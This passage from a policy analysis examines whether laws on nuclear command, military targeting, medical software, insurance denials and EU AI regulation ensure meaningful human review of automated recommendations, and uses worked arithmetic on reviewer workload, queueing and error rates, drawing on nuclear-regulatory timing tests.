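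The subsection is a weak form of law. It states policy with the verb "should" and has no penalty, reporting duty or spending limit. A court would be unlikely to find an enforceable duty in it.

The phrase "positive human actions" rules out a system that would launch missiles unless someone stopped it, because failing to press a stop button is not a positive action. Congress thus rejected, at least as policy, the on-the-loop arrangement that the Navy accepts for the Phalanx gun. But the words "in execution of" limit the principle to what happens after the president decides. The text assumes that the president makes the decision and sets no conditions on how. A president could follow a machine's recommendation without question and still satisfy the principle, as long as people carried out the order.

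The section also doesn't bar AI from warning systems. Subsection (a) describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early warning networks and strategic communications, but calls for care to avoid putting critical strategic assets at greater risk. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* supports the same interpretation of what the policy allows. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, so its interpretation carries some weight.

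The executive branch has made a wider promise. In May 2026 the Trump administration told other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The word "informing", which is not in section 1638, appears to cover the people who assess a warning before it reaches the president. A later administration could drop the promise without a vote.

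### The proposed bans on launching and targeting

The Senate Armed Services Committee's text for fiscal year 2027 would go beyond a statement of policy and prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The Coons-Reed Senate bill had a similar prohibition but allowed exceptions in other statutes. That allowance probably makes little difference, since a later Congress could create an exception anyway.

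The committee's ban would forbid an American system that retaliated automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) cites Perimeter, a Russian system for semi-autonomous retaliation, and warns that doubts about whether US forces could strike back after a Chinese attack might revive interest in an American equivalent.

The ban would have much less effect on an ordinary launch under attack, in which software might identify the missiles, estimate where they will land and rank the responses. A president who accepted the top-ranked response within a minute would comply with the ban, because the president would still have made the decision.

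Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would apply to an earlier stage of the process. The Arms Control Association describes it as banning the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, which the committee's text does not do. The ban would matter most when time is short, because a president with a few minutes has to choose from plans that others have already written. If software picked the targets in those plans, it would have shaped the president's decision long before the crisis began.

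Gillibrand's bill also defines a class of "high-consequence" AI applications, which can include any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications. A senior official would have to approve each one in writing after testing and legal review, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before its first deployment. AI in early warning could therefore face review even though the bill might not prohibit it. This review would happen in peacetime, when officials have months instead of minutes to examine the software. Neither this bill nor the committee's ban appears to have become law.

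### What other nuclear states have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment in government, regards reserving this decision for humans as a safeguard. The commitment is a joint political statement, not a treaty, and it doesn't mention the warnings that might prompt a decision to use the weapons.

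The other main nuclear powers have made comparable promises in different words. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey includes the following statements.

| State | Recent position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in nuclear weapons, under the highest military and political leaders (2026) |
| China | People must take "ultimate responsibility", with all relevant weapons under human control (November 2025) |
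| United Kingdom | Human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", whatever AI its strategic systems use (2022) |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions (2022, noted again in its 2026 treaty report) |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it |

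The survey lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. The British and French governments have gone furthest in their written commitments, because they and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in informing decisions as well as executing them. The Russian government has opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define the term. Pakistan's government uses the phrase.

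The nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not holding talks on enforcing the principle. An outside government would struggle to check compliance in any case. It might learn that an officer sits at a console in a foreign warning centre, but it could hardly find out how often that officer questions the software.

### Whether a final human decision is enough

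Critics of these promises argue that a person can make the final decision after machines have largely settled it. Software could classify a radar signal as a missile, recommend targets, and estimate when the warheads will land, and therefore how long the president has to decide. With ten minutes or less, the president cannot examine the raw data and has to rely on other people's accounts of it. If those people rely on the same software, their accounts may all come from a single source.

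The warning itself could be wrong. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has proved false, including those of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. Guerra notes that data on real nuclear strikes is scarce or nonexistent, so developers would have to train their models on simulations and substitute data. A model might then misread something its developers never simulated, such as an unusual radar reflection from the atmosphere.

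This danger may be smaller now than the critics suggest. According to Dumbacher, most upgrades in the current modernization of US nuclear weapons replace analog equipment with digital and don't necessarily add machine learning. The likely exceptions are planning, intelligence integration and early warning, where software could most influence a president's choice.

Supporters of AI in early warning reply that software could assess an attack faster than analysts do, leaving the president more of the missiles' flight time to deliberate. In the submarine case above, cutting warning and briefing from six minutes to two would give the president nine minutes instead of five, a larger proportional gain than in a land-based attack.

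*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that this gain may be an illusion. Even a highly accurate system can make a mistake, and a single false detection could start a nuclear war, so officials would have to check its output. Checking could be slower because the system might make errors that no human would, and its reasoning might be hard to follow. In the submarine example, a four-minute check would use up the whole gain, and a five-minute check would leave the president with less time than before.

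Software would save time only if analysis is causing the delay, and it may not be if officials are waiting for a missile to rise into radar view. Officials would also have to either trust the software enough to skip a full check or check its output while the conference is being set up. That trust would have to rest on tests, since no one has seen the software handle a real attack.

Amoroso and colleagues assume that checking comes after the software's answer and takes about as long as the software saved. That seems likely when the question is whether an attack is real, but less likely for simpler tasks such as connecting the conference or displaying data from several sensors together. The broader objection also depends on a president acting on a doubtful warning. The Congressional Research Service reports that defenders of the current posture think this unlikely, because a president could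 wait for better information and would be unlikely to take an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack.

The case for faster software is therefore stronger for the routine work around the decision than for judging whether missiles are really on their way. Even with routine work, the president would have longer to decide only if officials passed on the time they saved. They might instead use it to seek more confirmation or start the launch earlier, and neither section 1638 nor the committee's ban would reserve any of it for the president.

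## Rules on medical software, insurance denials and European human oversight

American law on medical software addresses time pressure more directly than the military texts do. If a doctor or nurse would probably have to act before checking a program's recommendation, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the program as a medical device, which it can regulate. State insurance laws and the European Union's rules focus on who decides and what power that person has, and mostly let employers decide how much time reviewers get.

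### When software escapes regulation as a device

The maker of a medical device may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support systems by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four conditions that software must meet to qualify:

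- It is not for acquiring, processing or analyzing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It is for displaying, analyzing or printing medical information, such as a patient's records or published clinical guidelines.
- It is for supporting or providing recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
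- It is for enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The independent-review condition comes closest to requiring a human decision. The FDA recommends that manufacturers meet it by explaining in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also flag missing or corrupted patient data. In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its users have enough time and training to assess the evidence, but the program still counts as a device because its maker has not adequately disclosed the inputs, the details of the test data or the variables behind each recommendation.

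This independence is narrower than the wording suggests. The professional can review the basis that the manufacturer has disclosed, but the condition does not require a source of information outside the software. That may matter little in an ordinary clinic, where the doctor can usually read the chart or question the patient.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA first tied the exemption to automation bias in its final guidance of September 2022, which Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reproduces despite the year in its title. The agency said professionals are more likely to rely too much on software when it gives a single answer instead of a list, and when an emergency leaves them no time to consider other information. It concluded that software for time-critical decisions fails the condition about recommendations, because it directs a professional's judgment instead of supporting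 it. Such software also failed the independent-review condition, because the professional was unlikely to have time for a review.

The 2022 guidance put programs that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under FDA regulation. Suchi Saria, who runs a startup with a sepsis alert platform, supported the guidance, according to MedTech Dive. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that are not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

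The critics had a point about the wording, since none of the four conditions mentions urgency or automation bias. Reading a need for time into "independently review" is easy to defend, because reviewing takes time, but reading it into "providing recommendations" is harder to defend, because an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation.

The FDA partly accepted this argument in its revision of January 6, 2026. It moved its discussion of automation bias to the independent-review condition and stopped treating urgency as a reason for software to fail the condition about recommendations. On January 29, it issued a corrected version that removed leftover references to time-critical decisions. The agency still says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, and software for time-critical decisions still counts as a device.

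The larger change concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA dropped its warning that people accept single answers too readily. Such software still formally fails the condition about recommendations, but the agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In 2022, a program that named one cancer drug for a patient was a device. The 2026 guidance lists a similar program, which identifies patients who fall within a drug's approved use, among programs that are not devices.

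Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. The law firm Cooley describes the updates as incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the changes "more than minor" and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment. Each description fits part of the revision, since the FDA changed little for software used in urgent decisions and a good deal for software that gives one answer.

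Urgency now often determines whether the FDA will enforce its requirements, as several pairs of examples in the guidance show. The agency does not intend to regulate a program that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event. It would regulate the same program if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. It similarly distinguishes software that recommends care for chronic low back pain from software that does so for acute back pain after an injury.

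The FDA does not specify how many minutes or hours make a decision time-critical. Its examples of time-critical software include a program that uses daily measurements to predict whether a heart failure patient will need to go to hospital, which might leave a doctor many hours to respond. The agency also cites little evidence on automation bias, referring only to a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision-support systems. It counts errors by people who had no time to check the software as automation bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues would not do, but a nurse without time to check cannot catch the software's mistake under either definition.

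### A sepsis alert and a list of cholesterol drugs

Two of the FDA's examples show how the test works. One program searches a patient's medical information for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm. The other uses a patient's cholesterol levels and demographics to list drugs a doctor might consider, perhaps at a routine visit.

| Condition | Sepsis alert | List of cholesterol drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzes no images, signals or patterns | Met, if it uses only separate results from the patient's record | Met |
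| Works with medical information | Met | Met |
| Supports a professional with recommendations | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive | Met, because it offers options |
| Lets the professional independently review the basis | Not met, because the decision is time-critical | Met, if the maker explains the inputs, method and evidence |
| Result | Medical device | Not a device |

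The FDA's leniency towards single answers does not help the maker of the sepsis alert, because the alert also fails the independent-review condition. If the program analyzed hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen, it would also fail the two conditions about data, because the agency treats repeated measurements as a pattern.

The FDA therefore treats a shortage of time as a reason for an outside regulator to review a product, and it keeps urgent software under regulation because users cannot check it. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon does the opposite, exempting some fast defensive weapons from senior review because their operators cannot wait. Both agencies still accept that a person may have no time to examine the machine's answer, and both rely on testing beforehand.

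### What the doctor may still do in a hurry

The FDA's test classifies software but does not require doctors to deliberate. A doctor who accepts the first cholesterol drug on the list after two seconds does not violate section 520(o)(1)(E), and the software remains exempt because the test depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to enable. If the doctor's carelessness harms the patient, the remedy is malpractice law or professional discipline.

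The FDA assumes that users of exempt software will have "sufficient time and training" to understand the basis for its recommendations. But the hospital sets the doctor's schedule, and the FDA's test places no duty on it. A clinic could cut its appointments from twenty minutes to ten without changing the legal status of any program its doctors use. Regulating a sepsis alert as a device may make the alert more accurate, but it doesn't give the nurse more time to respond.

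### State laws that reserve insurance denials to a clinician

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, regulates utilization review, in which a health insurer checks whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

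Insurers may still use AI in utilization review as long as a qualified professional decides whether care is medically necessary, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) adds that the software must follow clinical criteria, avoid discrimination and be open to audit. Senator Becker's office justified the law in a press release by saying that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's medical history and needs.

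The restriction applies to denials and changes, not approvals, so an insurer could let software approve simple requests by itself and keep its clinicians' time for requests it might refuse. This seems a sensible use of scarce reviewers, because a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

SB 1120 also requires the clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The bill sets maximum times for the review but no minimum. The maximum is generally five business days for a request made before or during treatment, and 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. An insurer with a growing backlog can meet those deadlines by hiring more clinicians or by spending less time on each request.

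Several other states passed comparable laws in 2025, with important differences in wording:

- Arizona's House Bill 2175 requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.
- Maryland's House Bill 820 bars AI from replacing the role of a health care provider in the decision, and from denying, delaying or modifying care.
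- Nebraska's Legislative Bill 77 prevents an insurer from using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for a medical-necessity denial.
- Texas's Senate Bill 815 bars an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", though insurers may use such systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

None of these laws appears to fix a minimum review time either. Nebraska's wording is probably the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer could point to a clinician's signature as a second basis for the denial. Arizona's most directly addresses rubber-stamping, because a director who signs without looking at the file has not exercised judgment. But a regulator would have to prove that the director didn't look, most likely from records of how long the director had each file open.

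A minimum review time would be easier to enforce, but crude. A request with one missing document may need much less time than a dispute over cancer treatment, and a clinician could leave a file open without reading it. Even so, a low minimum would make it harder for an insurer to defend denials that its doctors sign within seconds.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers far more than medicine and insurance. Its high-risk systems include AI for employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

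- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A deployer that breaks this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

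Neither article mentions review time. "Necessary support" might include enough staff to give each case proper attention, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. A system's instructions for use could still set a minimum time, since providers may specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out and deployers must follow the instructions. If a provider specified two minutes for each recommendation, a deployer that allowed ten seconds would arguably break the law. However, providers have little commercial reason to write such an instruction, because it would make their product look slow.

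The clause on automation bias is weaker than it appears. It requires a provider to enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, and a provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. But a reviewer who knows about the bias may still have 300 cases to finish by evening, and too little time to check each one properly. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls much of that context, including the workload.

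Regulators will also struggle to test whether oversight is effective, a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An inspector can confirm that a stop button works by pressing it, but finding out whether a tired employee would notice a reason to press it requires an experiment with people, or records of what employees did when the system was wrong. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could help if they record when each recommendation appeared and when the reviewer responded.

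### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces from a street camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Under this rule each person has to judge the match, whereas a nuclear launch crew only authenticates an order. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed one false match in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in 25. But reviewers who see the same poor photograph and confidence score, under the same time pressure, will tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second reviewer would help less than this suggests.

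The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border officers are among the most likely users of this technology, so a government could remove the second check in many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

When police use such software on recorded footage, Article 26 would still prohibit any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on its output. For a targeted search in a criminal investigation, police must normally also request authorization from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours. They do not need authorization for the initial identification of a suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence.

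### Later dates and a military exclusion

Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. For high-risk systems in the areas the Act lists, such as employment and law enforcement, it will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, a category in which the National Law Review includes medical devices, it will apply from August 2, 2028.

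Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore sell a hiring program in November 2027 and avoid the oversight rules as long as it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to ensure that their employees had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must only take measures to support that understanding.

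The Act does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). A program that only recommends targets to a European army therefore needs no human oversight under Article 14. *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, partly explains the exclusion by describing public international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI. That framework does not yet include specific rules for autonomous weapons.

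### What counts as a human decision under the GDPR

For now, the main general European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, those that EU or national law authorizes, and those to which the person has explicitly consented. When relying on a contract or consent, an organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. In those cases, a human may become involved only after the person complains about an automated decision.

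An organization can avoid Article 22 by having an employee take part in each decision, so regulators and courts have had to settle how much that employee must do. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required oversight to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines come close to requiring three of the four conditions for a real decision, but they don't require that the reviewer have enough time.

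In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court was not persuaded that the review had been much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications. Uber therefore had to show what its reviewers contributed, not just that they were involved.

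The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan to a customer with a poor SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law could leave the customer unprotected, because the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

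This ruling gives the override rate some legal importance. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. A court applying the SCHUFA test would not need to know whether overrides were rare because reviewers were careless or because the scores were accurate, since the test depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score. The Court of Justice did not say how often a lender must depart from a score to show that its employees really decide, and neither ruling set a minimum review time.

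In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

### How the texts compare

The table compares these rules with the two American texts on weapons, using the four conditions for a real decision. For the GDPR, it includes the regulators' guidelines and the court rulings.

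| Text | Time | Information | Competence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No minimum review time | Readable interface showing the system's status; no outside source required | Operators must have training | Procedures for switching functions off; no protection for an operator who refuses to fire |
| Section 1638 (nuclear weapons) | None | None for the president | None | None; people must act to carry out the president's decision |
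| FDA test for exempt software | No exemption for time-critical uses; no minimum for others | Basis of the recommendation | Professional user, whom the FDA expects to have enough training | Professional should not rely primarily on the software; no protection for disagreeing with it |
| California SB 1120 | Maximum time for a decision; no minimum for a review | Treating doctor's recommendation, patient's history and circumstances | Licence and competence in the clinical issues | Only a clinician may deny or modify; no protection for one who rejects the software's advice |
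| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None | System's capacities, limitations and output | Necessary competence and training | Authority to disregard, override or reverse the output |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No minimum, but a token review does not count | All relevant data | Competence to change the decision | Authority to change the decision |

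## How much time review needs: the arithmetic of workload and error

The law sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation, so the time available depends on how many reviewers an organization employs and how many cases its software sends them. Arithmetic can show when a reviewer has too little time to decide anything and when review does more harm than good. The worked examples use illustrative numbers, not measurements.

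### Review time per case

The time available for each case is:

review time = (reviewers × working minutes × share of time usable) ÷ cases

Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and its targeting software produces 960 recommendations a day. The reviewers have 4,800 minutes between them, or five minutes for each recommendation. If breaks, handovers and computer trouble take up a fifth of the shift, four minutes remain. Now suppose a software update raises the output to 9,600 recommendations a day. With the same interruptions, the ten reviewers have 24 seconds for each one. The headquarters would need 100 reviewers to get back to four minutes, and training the additional 90 would take much longer than installing the update.

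Reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. If they cleared nine-tenths of the 9,600 cases in ten seconds each, they would have two and a half minutes for each of the other 960. But they would need a way to tell which cases deserve the extra time. If they relied on the software's confidence score, they would spend the least time on the errors with the highest scores.

An organization can also reduce the number of cases that people review. *How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes bringing in human experts only on appeal. This could suit insurance claims, because a patient who learns of a denial can contest it, but a person on a target list has no chance to appeal.

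### Queues and deadlines

Even four minutes is an upper limit, because cases arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. A reviewer with nothing to do at nine o'clock can't save that time for a rush at eleven. The busier the reviewers are on average, the less spare time they have to clear a backlog before the next burst.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for a single reviewer:

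average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of usable time that the reviewer is busy. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. As u approaches 100%, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table gives the long-run average wait when a review takes four minutes on average. The last column uses a more complicated formula for ten reviewers who share one queue.

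| Share of time busy | One reviewer | Ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 49 seconds |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| 99% | 6.6 hours | 39 minutes |

Sharing a queue shortens waits a great deal, but they still rise steeply as reviewers get close to being busy all the time. Ten reviewers who spent the full four minutes on each of 960 cases would use all their available time. To use only 90% of it, they would have to finish each case in about three minutes and 36 seconds.

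When a case has a deadline, time spent in the queue leaves less time for review. If a vehicle will probably stay where it is for eight minutes, and its case waits almost seven minutes in the queue, the reviewer has little more than a minute for a four-minute check. If the case expires, a system with a human in the loop misses the target, while one with a human on the loop acts anyway. The reviewers may well avoid both outcomes by working faster, which also shortens the queue. A supervisor who monitors only the backlog would then not notice that the checks had become superficial.

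The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, warns of a similar problem in control rooms. According to its guidance, a high workload makes a crew's performance "fragile", with little or no margin for added complications, even when the crew completes its tasks accurately and on time (NRC, 2016).

### When review improves accuracy

Whether review is worth the time depends on three rates. Let e be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If every error caught leads to the right outcome, then:

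change in accuracy = ec − (1 − e)w

Suppose the machine is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of its correct advice. Out of 100 recommendations, 90 are correct, and the reviewer turns 4.5 of those into errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of the ten wrong recommendations corrects six, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. A reviewer who catches 20% corrects two, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. The reviewer has to catch 45% of the machine's errors just to keep accuracy at 90%.

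A more accurate machine is harder to improve on. If it were wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who caught every error but also rejected 5% of its correct advice would lower accuracy by about four points. A reviewer who approves everything leaves accuracy unchanged, and so can do better than a hurried one who rejects cases on impulse.

The share of errors that reviewers catch probably depends on how much time they have, and experiments can measure this. Suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60% of the errors with four minutes per recommendation but only 20% with 24 seconds. At 960 recommendations a day, with four minutes for each, 96 are wrong and about 38 of those get through. At 9,600 a day, with 24 seconds for each, 960 are wrong and 768 get through. Ten times as many recommendations therefore lead to twenty times as many wrong approvals.

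### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but striking the wrong building is usually worse than failing to strike the right one. Suppose every recommendation is to strike, and a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a missed one. Each error caught then prevents ten units of harm, and each correct recommendation rejected causes one. The table compares this with the opposite case, in which a missed strike does ten times as much harm as a wrong one. The machine is still wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer still rejects 5% of its correct recommendations.

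| Errors caught | Change in accuracy | Net benefit per 100 cases if a wrong strike costs ten times a missed one | Net benefit per 100 cases if a missed strike costs ten times a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1.5 points | +55.5 units | −39 units |
| 20% | −2.5 points | +15.5 units | −43 units |

The weaker reviewer lowers accuracy but is now worth having, because preventing two wrong strikes avoids more harm than 4.5 missed strikes cause. The break-even catch rate falls from 45% to 4.5%. The last column might describe a ship under missile attack, where a needless refusal could sink the ship. Even the better reviewer does harm there, which supports letting the Phalanx fire automatically. But if the radar contact might be an airliner, a wrong strike could easily be the more harmful error.

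A positive result doesn't prove that anyone exercised judgment. If a wrong strike counts ten times as much as a wrong refusal, even a reviewer who rejected one recommendation in twenty at random would reduce the loss by half a unit per 100 cases. This is because the machine is so poor by that standard that approving all 100 of its recommendations would produce a loss of 100 units, while refusing them all would produce a loss of 90. With the weaker reviewer the loss is 84.5 units, only a little better than never striking. An army that accepted these figures would have good reason to improve the machine or stop using it, whatever it did about review.

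### How nuclear regulators test for time

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets reactor designers "credit" an operator's action, meaning that a safety analysis may rely on the operator to act in time, only if they show that the action is both feasible and reliable. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a 2007 NRC report on what operators do outside the control room after a fire, explains the difference.

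The time available runs from the first cue to the moment harm would occur if nobody acted. The time required includes noticing and diagnosing the problem, fetching equipment, walking to the right place, acting, and checking that the action worked. An action is feasible if operators can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible.

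Plants use demonstrations to measure how long a response takes, but demonstrations usually go more smoothly than real emergencies. Operators in a real fire may meet smoke, locked doors and people shouting instructions. The NRC therefore asked a panel of six experts how much extra time to allow. In one scenario, two operators and the control room needed 24 minutes to protect a cooling system. The experts estimated that this would take between 1.25 times and about twice as long in real conditions. After working through other scenarios, they agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC published the factor of two as an illustration, not a fixed rule.

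The NRC's 2016 guidance accepts another margin, equal to the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible mistake. The NRC normally expects all of a plant's crews to take part in simulator tests, and every crew must finish in time with the margin included. If the gap between the time available and the time required is less than 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely. If a manual action can't pass, the guidance says that "automation should be considered".

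The American Nuclear Society's standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, took a more uniform approach. According to its introduction, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, the 1994 edition set the minimum time a plant's design had to allow before designers could rely on an operator's action. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants calculate, validate and track the time limits.

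Fixed intervals are easier to apply than to justify. In 1995 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards opposed using the 1994 edition to settle which actions to automate, because it could not review the edition's technical basis. The committee repeated the concern in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The NRC closed the question that year without a new time rule, relying on better training, simulators and emergency procedures. The NRC's *Item B-17* summarizes an earlier analysis that assumed trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. Those assumptions were rough, and the staff acknowledged very large uncertainties.

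Regulators also watch for later changes that leave operators less time. In 1996 the Salem Unit 2 reactor in New Jersey adopted a new procedure for switching the source of emergency cooling water, which assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small leak. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that the plant lacked adequate evidence that crews could do so in that time if a particular valve failed. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the failure, and its analysis left out credible operator errors. The NRC concluded that the change had needed its review and approval.

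### What the test would ask of a weapons mandate

A military version of the test would start with the checks that could change an officer's answer, such as opening the drone footage, finding out how old it is and calling a nearby unit. Testers would time several crews doing these checks with a realistic number of cases waiting. If the checks took 90 seconds, the panel's factor of two would require three minutes per recommendation. The ten reviewers in the earlier example have 3,840 usable minutes a day, so they could handle at most 1,280 recommendations. With 9,600 a day, they would fail the test badly. The headquarters would then have to cut the number of recommendations, add reviewers or stop claiming that a person decides each strike.

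A time test would set a minimum standard for the demonstration of human judgment that Directive 3000.09 already requires in its senior review. The Salem case suggests adding a rule that a large increase in the pace of recommendations requires a new approval, even if the weapon has not changed.

If targeting followed nuclear practice, the officer reviewing a recommendation would also need evidence that doesn't come from the program that made it. The NRC's 2024 guidance on digital control systems accepts manual action as a backup only if the equipment supporting that action is unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system.

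The comparison with reactor accidents has limits. Physics sets the deadline in a reactor accident and doing nothing leads to harm, whereas in many strikes a commander sets the pace and doing nothing is safest for people nearby. A mandate could therefore require automatic refusal when time runs out, but that rule would be dangerous for a ship under missile attack. An army could also cheat by leaving slow checks off the list. Errors are also harder to confirm in a strike, because nobody may ever learn for certain who was in a building, while a simulator can show whether a valve has closed correctly.

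### Whether a person can check the machine at all

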